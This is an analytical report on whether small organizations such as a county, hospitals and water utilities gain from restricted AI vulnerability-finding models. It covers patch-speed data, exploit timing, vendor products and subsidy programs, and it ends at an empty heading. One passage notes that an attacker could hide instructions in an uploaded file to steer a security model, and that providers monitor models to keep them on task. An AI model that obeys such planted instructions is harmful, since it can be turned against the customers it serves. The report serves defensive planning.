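Verizon's patching data cover flaws in the KEV catalog at more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop. In 2025 these organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Because most of the flaws were not fully fixed, the 43-day median probably covers only those that were, and the median for all of the flaws would be much longer. The typical organization also had about 50% more of these flaws to patch in 2025, roughly 16 compared with 11 the year before.

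Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning and contributed data to Verizon's report, puts the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it at 9 days (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Yet 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% showed no sign of ever closing.

Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, whereas Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when the organization has dealt with it everywhere. If a county patches 199 computers on day 9 and one it had overlooked on day 43, its median per machine is 9 days, but the county as a whole took 43. An attacker who can reach the overlooked computer can exploit the flaw until day 43, even though the other 199 are patched.

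*Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026) used internet scans by Bitsight, an affiliate of the credit-rating company, to follow about 9,500 organizations that issue debt. Half of the KEV flaws were no longer detectable after 87 days, compared with 59 days for those used in ransomware attacks and 107 days for flaws with no known attacks. Moody's counts from when the scanner first detects a flaw and treats the flaw as closed once the scanner hasn't detected it for 15 days, so moving a server behind a firewall counts as a fix. The scans can detect only about 35% of the flaws in the KEV catalog, but they cover machines that criminals can also see.

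Slow patching is an old problem. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* describes an earlier Bitsight study that used 2023 data on 1.4 million organizations.

Most of the newer figures also predate staged access. Verizon's data end in November 2025. Moody's published another report in October 2026, but it used the same scans, which end in February. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports Moody's warning that both patching and attacks may have changed since then. None of these studies can show whether Glasswing or Daybreak made anyone patch faster.

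### Are small organizations slower?

There seem to be no good figures for organizations with one or two IT employees. Qualys's data come from organizations that already scan for flaws. Moody's follows organizations large enough to borrow from investors, which can include a county but not a ten-person accounting firm.

Moody's found that in an average month of 2025, 78% of the organizations with the most internet-facing systems had a KEV flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days, compared with 7.2% of those with the fewest. Much of this gap could exist because organizations with more systems have more chances of having an old flaw. If every machine had a 1% chance of carrying one, an office with 10 machines would have about a 10% chance of having at least one, and an office with 200 would have an 87% chance. When Moody's compared how quickly organizations fixed flaws, those with more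 systems were at least as fast as those with fewer.

Old flaws are also more common in some sectors than in others. More than 60% of educational institutions had an old KEV flaw in an average month, compared with less than a third of utilities and of regional and local governments in advanced economies. Universities run large, mixed networks that include students' systems, so the result may not apply to a small school district.

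Smaller companies also seem to do better in a survey by the software vendor Chainguard. The IT Nerd (2026), in *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*, reports that 27% of security leaders at companies with less than $250 million in revenue admitted doing so at least sometimes. But a firm that never scans its computers can truthfully say it doesn't knowingly leave vulnerabilities unpatched. The smaller companies' main complaint, mentioned by 59%, was difficulty testing patches. Anthropic has advised organizations to shorten patch testing, but that is hard for an office with no spare server to test on.

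French shipping and port companies provide rare evidence that includes many small organizations. Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, used public records and existing scan data to examine 129 organizations in March 2026. The French companies, many of them small or medium-sized coastal operators, averaged 4.0 security problems, compared with 2.3 for the mostly larger international operators. The larger operators presumably have more systems, so the smaller companies probably had considerably more problems per machine.

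Vallet and Monnier emailed reports about 43 of the domains and checked again in November. Of the 79 serious problems they could recheck, 42 (53%) were gone. The rate was 52% where they had sent a report and 54% where they hadn't. Many of these problems were open ports or bad settings rather than missing patches, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, a single email telling a small organization about a flaw does not seem to make a fix more likely. Using a model to produce more reports would run into the same problem.

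Paying someone else to patch isn't always faster. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. A delay at one provider can expose all its customers.

### How soon attacks begin

Published estimates of the time to exploit vary even more than those of patch latency. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and attack in the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of the exploitation it tracked starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). These figures cover only 43 high and critical flaws that attackers had newly begun to use. CrowdStrike found even faster attacks on flaws that already had public exploit code, with 91% of those that attackers used coming under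 attack within 48 hours (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*).

Google's Mandiant unit, which investigates break-ins, estimates that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw was minus seven days in 2025, compared with 63 days in 2018. The average is negative because attackers now routinely use flaws before a patch is released, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). A few attacks that went unnoticed for months can greatly lower an average, so minus seven doesn't mean that most attacks start a week before the patch. But installing patches faster doesn't protect an organization from attacks that start before the patch is released.

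In *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, Heaton (2026) measured the time between a flaw's publication and its listing in CISA's KEV catalog. The median for 1,732 flaws was 242 days. CISA listed 13.3% of them on or before the day of publication and 45% of them over a year after publication.

A listing date can come long after the first attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, studied 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found that about two-thirds of the available dates were catalog listings. Of all the dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalog added or imported a large batch, such as the 287 flaws CISA listed on its catalog's first day in 2021. The paper's own median of 298 days from disclosure to recorded exploitation is probably too long for the same reason. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7% of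 the flaws, so for most of them public records don't show whether the patch or the attack came first.

Attackers probably start exploiting a few new flaws within days and keep using old ones against organizations that never installed the patch. The county therefore has to install a few urgent updates quickly and also find the machines it missed last year.

Subtracting Rapid7's three days from Verizon's 43 gives an exposure window of about 40 days. The figure is rough because Verizon counts from when a scan detects the flaw, while Rapid7 counts from disclosure. Even an organization that patches in nine days would be exposed for six days.

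The time to exploit marks the first known attack on anyone. Criminals may take weeks to reach a rural county, so the county still benefits from patching sooner. In the 2025 SharePoint attacks, at least two groups used the flaw before Microsoft had a patch and three more began afterward, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A county that patched promptly could have kept out the three later groups. Moody's expects AI to make smaller organizations cheaper to attack and therefore more attractive as targets, which may shorten the time they have to patch.

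### Four times as many disclosures

The number of flaws the county has to consider has risen sharply. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security said that researchers and suppliers disclosed 17,060 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 4,274 in the same month a year earlier (Quinlan, 2026, *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*). He attributed the rise to more people looking for flaws with better tools, including AI, and not to worse software.

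In October, Microsoft alone patched 1,413 flaws, more than in any previous full year, according to *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem* (Selden, 2026). New entries in the US government's vulnerability database peaked at 5,461 in the week of October 12 (Ward, 2026, *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*). Disclosures were already rising before October. Google counted 5,045 in January and 10,477 in July.

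Rose cautioned that about 90% of disclosed flaws are not practically exploitable. If that share was the same in both years, the number that attackers could realistically use roughly quadrupled, from about 430 a month to 1,700. Google's count of newly exploited flaws grew more slowly, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026. Bitsight's *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) reported that attackers were using less than 4% of known flaws.

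Suppose 2% of all disclosures concern software the county runs, and its IT employee can install 100 patches a month. In October 2025 about 85 patches arrive, and the employee can keep up. A year later 341 arrive, and the backlog grows by 241 a month. At that rate, it reaches about 2,900 patches after another year, not counting flaws that don't have an upstream fix yet.

This assumes that every flaw needs its own patch, which is too pessimistic. A single monthly Windows update can fix hundreds of flaws, and some software updates itself. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

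| Assumption | Patches to install, October 2025 | Patches to install, October 2026 | Monthly growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw needs its own patch | 85 | 341 | 241 |
| Half of the flaws are in software that updates itself | 43 | 171 | 71 |
| Each patch fixes three flaws | 28 | 114 | 14 |
| Both of these apply | 14 | 57 | 0 |
| The county patches only the exploitable 10%, one flaw at a time | 9 | 34 | 0 |

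The approach in the last row is harder than it looks because someone has to work out which 34 of the 341 notices matter. Reading all of them at five minutes each would take 28 hours a month, and an employee with four hours a week for security has about 17. A public AI model could do some of this sorting using the county's list of products and versions.

The KEV catalog is a much shorter list. The typical organization in Verizon's data had only about 16 KEV flaws to fix in a year. But CISA adds a flaw after attacks have begun. In 2025, Qualys's customers had fixed 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6% the year before. The share fell because the total number of cases grew by 78%, while the number fixed before listing grew by only 30%.

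### Software that updates itself and equipment that can't

The county has the least work when the supplier installs the patch. If the county uses a cloud email or payroll service, the supplier repairs its own servers and every customer gets the fix. Browsers download their own updates, and employees only have to restart the browser. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and those fixes could reach a small office without any work by its IT employee. This may be the clearest way staged access has already helped under-resourced defenders, although nobody has measured how many attacks it prevented.

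ENISA warns that automatic updates can also cause downtime, which small organizations may find harder to manage than large ones. Cloud services can fail too. During a Microsoft outage in November 2026, many government organizations lost their email, and some lost access to shared files. Rose advised them to have another way to communicate. For ordinary office software, an occasional morning of downtime is probably better than weeks of exposure, but a county may reasonably decide otherwise for its ambulance dispatch system.

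Servers in the county's own building take more work to patch. The SharePoint attacks affected copies that organizations ran themselves, while customers of Microsoft's cloud version had nothing to patch. The land-records server is like those local copies because the county's IT employee has to install every update.

Firewalls and remote-access equipment are especially risky because they face the internet. Moody's found that the KEV catalog contains a disproportionate number of flaws in these products. A small office may have only one firewall, so updating it disconnects everyone. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanning, found that government bodies took an average of 116 days to fix one Cisco firewall flaw that spies had used, although federal agencies had a seven-day deadline. Education and utilities were among the slowest sectors.

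Hospitals and utilities also own equipment that they can't patch whenever they like. A hospital often has to wait for the manufacturer to approve an update to a scanner or infusion pump, and then for a time when no patient needs it. Moody's cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that writes security standards, on similar problems with industrial equipment. Updates need extensive testing and can interrupt production, and they may not exist for older systems.

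If the manufacturer has stopped supporting a device, the exposure window ends only when the owner replaces or disconnects it. Better flaw-finding could then increase a hospital's risk, because publishing a flaw gives attackers the details when there is no patch to install. The hospital could put the device on a separate network with no internet connection, which limits the damage without a patch but requires someone who knows how to do it. Replacing the device may cost far more than the hospital's yearly security budget.

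### How breaches at small organizations begin

Attackers now break into organizations most often by exploiting software flaws, according to Verizon. Its 2026 report found that 31% of breaches began this way, up from 20% in the previous edition. The table gives the shares for groups that include many under-resourced defenders.

| Victims | Exploited flaws | Phishing | Stolen or misused passwords |
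|---|---|---|---|
| All organizations | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 26% | 9% | 13% |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Public administration | 40% | 20% | 8% |

At small and medium-sized businesses, about a quarter of breaches started with software flaws, slightly more than with phishing and compromised passwords combined. Together, the three account for only 48% of breaches, so about half started in some other way. Some may have started with a caller who posed as technical support and talked an employee into granting access.

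The 40% figure for public administration needs careful interpretation, partly because the sector includes national agencies that foreign spies target. Espionage was a motive in a third of its breaches. Verizon's overall figures also exclude breaches caused by staff mistakes and misuse. People inside the organization were behind 44% of public-sector breaches, often because they sent documents to the wrong person. If the 40% excludes these cases too, flaws started closer to 22% of all public-sector breaches.

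Other sources broadly agree that flaws matter but rank the causes of intrusions differently. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers got in through flaws in 32% of intrusions, phone-based deception in 11% and phishing emails in 6%. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026) quotes an analysis of opportunistic attacks in which stolen passwords were the most common cause, at 38%, followed by unpatched firewalls and similar devices, at 29%.

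Verizon's 26% is a rough upper limit on the share of small-business breaches that finding and patching flaws could prevent. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a breach each year. If better models and instant patching stopped every attack that began with a flaw, its risk would fall to 7.4%, assuming the attackers gave up instead of trying a stolen password. Stopping half of those attacks would leave the risk at 8.7%. The limit would rise if criminals used AI to exploit more flaws, and Verizon's data are too old to show whether they have done so since April.

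Some of that benefit also depends on other companies. A supplier or another third party was involved in 55% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses. A firm that installs every patch can still lose data through its payroll company, though a model that helped the payroll company find flaws in its own systems might prevent that.

Password problems can take as long to fix as software flaws. The outside companies whose cloud accounts Verizon examined took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings about weak passwords and excessive permissions.

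Even for breaches that begin with flaws, fixing the oldest flaws may matter more than patching faster on average. Moody's found that sectors with more long-unpatched KEV flaws later had more breaches, but it found no clear relationship between breaches and average repair speed. This is weak evidence of cause, since sectors with large networks may simply have more of both old flaws and breaches. It is still plausible that old flaws lead to breaches, as Moody's suggests, because an attacker needs only one way in. The county might reduce its risk more by finding the forgotten server in the library basement than by cutting its usual delay from 43 days to 30.

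## Do security products and managed services carry the capability to small organizations?

The county's IT employee is mostly short of time, and a security product or hired service can save some. If the company that runs the county's firewall uses a restricted model, the county could benefit without applying for access or knowing which model is involved. AI companies and security vendors have announced many such arrangements since June 2026, but few are clearly on sale to an organization as small as the county.

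### Giving customers the result without the model

Anthropic considers direct access to a model the riskiest arrangement because anyone who can type requests into it can try to steer it toward an attack. Anthropic's alternative is to let people receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert.

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reviews firewall rules. The county uploads its rules, the tool sends them to Mythos with the vendor's instructions, and the county gets back a list of dangerous rules with suggested replacements. Nobody at the county can ask for an exploit. A criminal who stole the county's password could read the list and use it against the county, but he couldn't easily use the model to attack anyone else. He might still hide instructions in an uploaded file, so Anthropic and its partners also check that the model stays within its task.

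OpenAI has a similar rule. Under the partner program described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), an approved security company can use the model but can't give its customers access to it.

Companies in Anthropic's verification program need separate approval before they use it for customers. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of offering:

- Managed service. The provider's staff use the model, review the results and give the customer a finished report or fix. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
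- Constrained product. Customers use a defensive tool, like the firewall reviewer, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these at the Defense tier only, and it must be able to retain the data.
- Unconstrained product. This covers everything else, including products that customers can prompt. Anthropic doesn't yet allow these.

Anthropic must approve each service or product separately, and it aims to decide in about a week. A service provider with five employees could therefore get Defense Access and permission to serve clients within two weeks, if Anthropic meets its targets.

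The managed-service rule could also let the county benefit from the Red Team tier. The county can't enter that tier itself, but a local penetration-testing firm might. A small firm without formal accreditation can apply if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

### Claude Security's 20-seat minimum

Anthropic's own constrained product is Claude Security, a code scanner. A person has to approve every patch it suggests. Customers need an Enterprise plan but, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, don't need to join the verification program.

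That plan requires at least 20 seats if bought online and 50 if bought through the sales team, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* The software company Runbear lists the price as $20 per seat per month, so the smallest plan costs $4,800 a year. Scanning costs extra, but new customers get up to $25,000 a month in credits until December 31.

Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, published at the product's launch in the spring, promised access "soon" for customers on the smaller Team plan. In December, Claude Security still required an Enterprise plan. Team plans start at two seats, or $480 a year. A two-person office can therefore apply to use Mythos directly through the Defense tier, but it can't buy the more tightly controlled product without paying for 18 seats it doesn't need. A plugin version of Claude Security is open to all users of Claude Code, Anthropic's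 coding tool, but it uses whichever models the customer already has.

The license is a bigger obstacle for the county than the price. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* limits scans to code that the customer owns and has the right to scan. This excludes programs licensed from someone else, and the only code the county owns is a few scripts and a permit form.

The land-records supplier is a much better customer. It owns the program, and the license lets it scan the open-source code in its codebase, so a scan could find the missing size check. If it passed the $4,800 on to its 60 counties, each would pay $80 a year, plus a share of the cost of scanning and the programmers' time. This may be the cheapest way for the county to benefit from Claude Security, but the supplier has to decide to buy it.

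### OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network

OpenAI's partner program, now called the Daybreak Defense Network, had more than 35 products and services in September. OpenAI described them as tools for "enterprise defenders". In August, it named 16 partners, including the consultancies Accenture, KPMG and PwC, whose usual clients are large companies and national governments.

OpenAI's current *Daybreak Defense Network* page describes how 16 partners use the models but lists no prices or minimum sizes. Five of the uses, such as checking an AI agent before installing it, deal at least partly with risks from customers' own AI systems and won't help a county office that has no AI agents.

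Some products are also less finished than the page suggests. OpenAI writes that Sophos Managed Risk "uses" OpenAI's models to verify whether an attacker could reach a flaw, but the security company Sophos said in its September announcement that this feature was still in development and that it would announce availability later. Sophos may have released it since. OpenAI says Cisco is still "validating" the models for its scanners.

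The Sophos feature could help the county work out which of its hundreds of monthly flaw notices matter. It would compare each flaw with the customer's patches, network, user accounts and existing protections, and return one of four verdicts: exploitable, blocked by a control, not reachable, or insufficient evidence. Sophos's analysts would review the results. If reliable, the feature would spare the county most of the reading, but a wrong "not reachable" verdict would leave a security hole that nobody planned to fix. Sophos is building it for enterprise and mid-market customers, which may not include the county.

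Sophos has already added OpenAI's models to its managed detection and response service, in which Sophos analysts watch customers' systems and investigate suspected attacks. About 40,000 of its 625,000 customers, or 6%, buy this service. The other 94% may benefit somewhat from better threat research, but no analyst with a restricted model is watching their systems.

### What vendors to small firms are offering

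Sophos also sells through more than 25,000 partners and counts over 7,000 of them as managed service providers. In August it announced that OpenAI had invited it to join an extension of the program for managed security services, according to Channel Insider's *Sophos, OpenAI Partner to Bring Frontier AI Security to MSPs*.

The firewall maker SonicWall (2026) aims most directly at small customers. It sells only through resellers and service providers, and gives a 200-person manufacturer as its example of a firm that needs help. When it joined OpenAI's program in June, it planned to use GPT-5.5 to help manage firewall policies, sort alerts and suggest repairs. Its chief executive said the company was "working toward" equal protection for small firms, and the announcement included no price or release date.

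Other vendors use the models internally. WatchGuard, whose products protect more than 1.5 million companies through 25,000 service providers and other partners, has access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs. It uses the models to test its own products and research threats. *Rapid7 Gains Access To Anthropic’s Project Glasswing To Explore Frontier AI* (Woolwine, 2026) describes similar internal work at Rapid7, whose membership brings the number of publicly named Glasswing members to at least 22.

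Vendors' testing of their own products might help small organizations sooner than a new AI feature would, because a fix to a vendor's firewall comes as an ordinary update and customers don't have to buy anything.

| Offering | Intended customers | Published price or minimum | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security with Mythos | Organizations that own code | 20 seats, about $4,800 a year, plus usage | On sale as a beta |
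| Claude Security plugin | Claude Code users | A Claude plan that includes Claude Code | Beta, using the customer's own models |
| Mythos in partners' products | The partners' existing customers | None given | "Coming soon" in August |
| Sophos exploit verification | Enterprise and mid-market | None given | In development in September |
| Sophos detection and response with OpenAI models | Enterprise, mid-market and commercial | None given | In use by Sophos |
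| SonicWall with GPT-5.5 | Small and mid-sized firms | None given | Planned features in June |
| WatchGuard's testing with both companies' models | No separate product | None | In use inside WatchGuard |

There is much less evidence about what these offerings have achieved. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* quotes an early user, an executive at Zscaler, as saying OpenAI's tools were finding vulnerabilities "at machine speed". Zscaler is a large security company and one of OpenAI's partners. The announcements contain no count of small customers using these products, or of flaws fixed and attacks stopped for them.

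### How many small organizations already pay a provider

The best figures on small firms come from Britain. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), found that 44% of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten employees) had an external cybersecurity provider, up from 39% a year earlier. The fieldwork ended in December 2025, so staged access did not cause the increase.

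American school districts have a similar figure. CoSN found that 44% outsourced security monitoring, more than any other IT task.

Two vendor surveys give more varied results. WatchGuard surveyed 842 IT and security professionals at organizations with 2 to 2,499 employees, and 48% used outside providers to supplement their own teams. Kaseya's *2026 Cybersecurity outlook* reports that about 30% of businesses shared IT work with a provider and 6% outsourced all of it. But 59% of Kaseya's respondents had a dedicated internal IT team, so many probably worked at organizations larger than the small ones considered here. Both companies sell software to service providers and benefit if outsourcing looks normal. None of these figures is specific to clinics or local governments.

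The most common services in WatchGuard's survey were network security and firewalls (65%), managed detection and response (57%), and risk assessment and vulnerability management (55%), according to TechInformed's *Concerns over AI threat push SMBs toward 24/7 security*. A flaw-finding model would be most useful in risk assessment and vulnerability management, and a provider that only manages a firewall may never look at the client's servers.

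More than half of Britain's smallest businesses would have to hire a provider before they could benefit from a better managed service. Those that already have a provider could benefit without changing anything, if the provider adopts the tools.

Many managed service providers are small too. CyberSmart, a British security company, cites government research that found 12,867 of them in the UK in 2025, with about 344,000 employees. The average is about 27 people each, and a few very large companies probably raise it. A provider with eight technicians may be nearly as short of time as its clients.

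### Sharing the work and the risk

Service providers could help small organizations because they can do some work once for many clients. The county spends 28 hours a month reading its flaw notices. Suppose a provider has 40 clients with mostly the same software. It would spend the same 28 hours reading the notices once, then an hour per client working out which ones apply. The total is 68 hours a month, or 1.7 hours per client.

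At $50 an hour, the provider spends $85 per client on work that would cost the county $1,400. It could charge several times that $85 and still save the county money. A model could reduce the reading further, but most of the saving in this example comes from sharing the work across clients, which the provider could have done without AI.

Installing patches is harder to share, and the ENISA survey found that many providers are slow at it. Better sorting won't help the county much if its provider already knows which patches to install but hasn't installed them.

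A provider that builds its service around one restricted model could lose that model suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Anthropic can also withdraw a company's access for breaking its policies. A clerical mistake can interrupt a service too, because a company on Anthropic's API that exceeds the Red Team tier's user limit loses program access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit. WatchGuard reduces this risk by using two AI companies, but a small provider may not want to pay for and learn two systems.

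The most serious risk is a break-in at the provider, which often holds administrator passwords for all its clients. In 2021, criminals used flaws in Kaseya's remote-management software to attack service providers and, through them, up to 1,500 other businesses. In November 2026, the security company Huntress warned of active attacks on ScreenConnect, a remote-access tool that many providers use (Whitlock, 2026, *Key channel headlines*). A provider that scans every client with an AI model may also keep a list of their unfixed flaws, which a thief could use to attack them.

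The risk of a breach through a provider could cancel the benefit of better tools. In the earlier example, a firm's 10% yearly risk of a breach falls to roughly 8.7% if better tools stop half of the attacks that begin with software flaws. If hiring its first provider adds a 1.4% yearly chance of a breach through that provider, the gain disappears. A firm that already gives a provider full control of its computers takes on little extra risk when the provider starts using a better model, so existing clients have the most to gain.

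Few small customers check how well a provider protects itself. DSIT found that 12% of micro businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses. Providers don't seem especially worried either. In a survey covered by IT Security Guru (2026), 19% listed supply-chain risk among their top concerns, up from 15% a year earlier. A British bill would put providers' role in the supply chain under closer scrutiny.

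Before hiring a provider because it has Mythos, the county should ask how the provider's technicians sign in to the tool that controls the county's computers.

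## What have subsidized programs achieved for cities, hospitals and utilities?

A county that can't afford a service provider may still get free help. Since June 2026, AI companies, security vendors and governments have started several programs for such organizations. Most have announced how much help they will give, but few have reported what it achieved.

If an AI company offers a city $50,000 in credits, it can truthfully announce that offer no matter what comes of it. The city may never apply. If it does, it may run one scan, find 30 flaws, fix four, and never learn whether a criminal would have used those four.

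The table compares what each program has published. It omits attacks prevented because none of the programs seems to have published an estimate.

| Program | Help offered | Organizations reached | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's $1 billion commitment | Subsidized models, training and support | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC | Models, training and hands-on help | "An initial group" | No figure | No figure |
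| Anthropic's credits for state and local governments | Up to $15 million in credits | California and Texas named | More than 40 in one state | No figure |
| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Models, engineers and threat research | 11 partner companies | No figure | No figure |
| Scan for Good, run by the security company Wiz | Free scans and help with repairs | No figure | No figure | "Hundreds" |
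| Project Watershed 250, a federal pilot in Texas | Free tools and assessments for water utilities | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Water Watch Center, a nonprofit effort | Free monitoring for small water utilities | More than 100 in contact | No figure | No figure |
| UK government exercises | Models and specialist help | 9 government organizations | 407 | All critical ones, number not given |

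### OpenAI's $1 billion

OpenAI announced its commitment on September 3 and wanted recipients to use the whole amount within six months, by early March 2027. Half of that time has passed. No public figures seem to exist on how much OpenAI has spent, how many organizations it has helped or how many of them are small.

The $1 billion covers training, technical support and partnerships as well as access to models. If OpenAI values the access at its normal prices, the program could cost the company much less than $1 billion. It is also unclear whether the total includes the half-price usage in OpenAI's agreement with governments.

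Small organizations would struggle to use that much. The county in the earlier estimate spent about $180 on model usage to check its code, software and settings. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, from CBS News. If each did as much checking as the county, the model usage would cost about $27 million in total, less than 3% of the commitment. The staff time, at $5,600 per system, would cost about $850 million.

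The six-month target may therefore favor organizations that can use credits quickly, such as a state government or a regional bank with millions of lines of its own code. Both are on OpenAI's priority list alongside water systems. Paying people to do the work would be slower but would probably help the county more.

OpenAI had already made a smaller offer after a wave of attacks on water systems. CISA saw attackers target more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July alone, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Attackers most often went through a programmable logic controller connected directly to a cellular modem. These controllers are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Route Fifty's *New ‘Water Watch Center’ launched to help small utilities stop cyberattacks* (2026)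 reported that more than 30 of the targeted systems were in Minnesota and that some officials suspected a link to Iran.

OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, along with access to Daybreak and technical help. It later reported that teams had used the support to review code and settings, write patches and confirm fixes while water service continued. It did not say how many utilities were involved or how many fixes they made. If the full $1 million in credits were split evenly among 100 systems, each would get $10,000, over 50 times the county's usage bill.

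Those utilities may have needed other help more than additional model usage. Suppose a town's water operator attached a modem to the controller on a storage tank to check the level from home. The urgent repair is to take the controller off the public internet, which doesn't require AI. The operator then needs a safer way to check the tank from home. A model could help him design one, or look through his settings for other exposed equipment, if he knows what information to give it.

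### Training through MS-ISAC

The pilot with MS-ISAC puts more emphasis on people, giving participants guided training and hands-on help. They use OpenAI's models to find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and work on repairs, according to Fox-Sowell. The organizers hope to develop a method that other public bodies can repeat.

MS-ISAC is well placed to spread such a method because it already serves thousands of public organizations, including utilities, hospitals, schools and police departments. The county's IT employee may also trust its advice more than a vendor's sales pitch. However, MS-ISAC lost its federal funding agreement in 2025.

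If the first participants are cities with three or four security specialists, their method may not work in an office with one IT employee. Neither partner seems to have published a list of participants or any results. The most useful result for the county would be staff hours per flaw fixed, with and without the model.

### Anthropic's credits and engineers

Anthropic's $15 million program for state and local governments, which started in June, is much smaller. Its credits cover Claude Security and Claude Code as well as the publicly available models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. StateScoop reported that larger local bodies, such as special districts that support power and water services, may also get places.

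If every recipient got the $100,000 maximum for smaller governments, the money would fund 150 recipients. The most recent MS-ISAC survey alone had 4,151 participants. Smaller awards would reach many more recipients, since $100,000 is more than 500 times the cost of the county's model usage.

Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic had only offered models and technical help to more than half of US states by October or had provided them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that the company had "offered" this support, while Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, writes that it had "given" it. A state that received an offer may not have acted on it, and a state agency that used the models may not have shared anything with its counties.

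Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program works through companies that protect infrastructure, not directly with utilities. Its 11 founding partners are four consulting firms (Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte and PwC), five security companies (CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) and two equipment makers (Hitachi and Rockwell Automation). They are supposed to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems with help from Anthropic's models and on-site engineers. Hitachi also joined Glasswing in June, according to Constantin, bringing the number of publicly named members to at least 23.

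Some of these partners could help small utilities they don't work with directly. Rockwell makes industrial controllers, so if it finds and fixes a flaw in one model, every utility that owns that model could install the update. The consulting firms, such as Deloitte, are less likely to help because small towns don't usually hire them.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's program is a subsidy. Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the company did not specify whether partners get free access or who pays for the computing. A partner that has to pay may pass the cost on to its customers. Anthropic reported that several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. It is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works.

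### What Scan for Good found at hospitals and a railway

Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, does more of the work itself. Its AI looks for weaknesses in an organization's public websites and applications, its researchers confirm them, and the company helps fix them. Any infrastructure operator can apply for a free scan, according to *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* (Geller, 2026).

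This would suit the county better than credits. The IT employee wouldn't have to collect code or export settings, and Wiz would remove the false alarms. But a scan of public websites and applications would miss problems deeper inside the network.

*Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026) describes five cases at public-interest organizations. The descriptions are short, so the last column of the table is partly a judgment.

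| Organization | What was wrong | What an attacker could have done | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| National archive | An administrator key on a public web server | Read, change or delete 8.8 million files | Configuration error |
| Public hospital | Missing access controls | See staff contact details and control a hospital-wide alert channel | Could be either |
| Private hospital | Unsafe file upload on an appointment site | Control a server and read patient records | Software flaw |
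| Municipality | A public data service that exposed private records | Read health and financial details of about 5,000 elderly residents | Probably a configuration error |
| Public rail operator | A leaked database with active administrator sessions | Change routes, schedules and announcements | Probably a configuration error |

A system with missing access controls doesn't check whether a visitor is allowed to do something. A programmer may have forgotten to write the check, or an administrator may have left it switched off, so the public hospital's problem could belong in either group.

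Upstream fixes, the main benefit expected from Glasswing, would probably have done little for most of these five organizations. Only the private hospital's problem was clearly a software flaw. The archive's administrator key, for example, was on its public server, and a patch for Windows or a web browser would not have removed it.

Scan for Good also covers technology companies. At a website-building company, it found a zero-day in a payment service shared by many online stores. The flaw exposed customers' names and partial card numbers. This example fits the upstream argument well because when the company repairs a shared service, it protects all the stores at once, including shops with no IT staff.

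Luttwak and Nagli of Wiz report that organizations fixed hundreds of exposures because of the program. This is the best repair figure from any American program, but they don't give the total number found or the share at hospitals and cities as opposed to technology companies. Wiz also sells security software and chose which cases to describe.

The repair work may explain the program's success more than the AI does. In the French maritime study, organizations that were emailed a report fixed their problems no more often than those that weren't. Wiz stayed involved until the affected organization had made the repair. That seems more promising, but without a comparison group, Wiz can't show how many of these problems the organizations would have found and fixed anyway.

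### What £13,000 of model usage found in Britain

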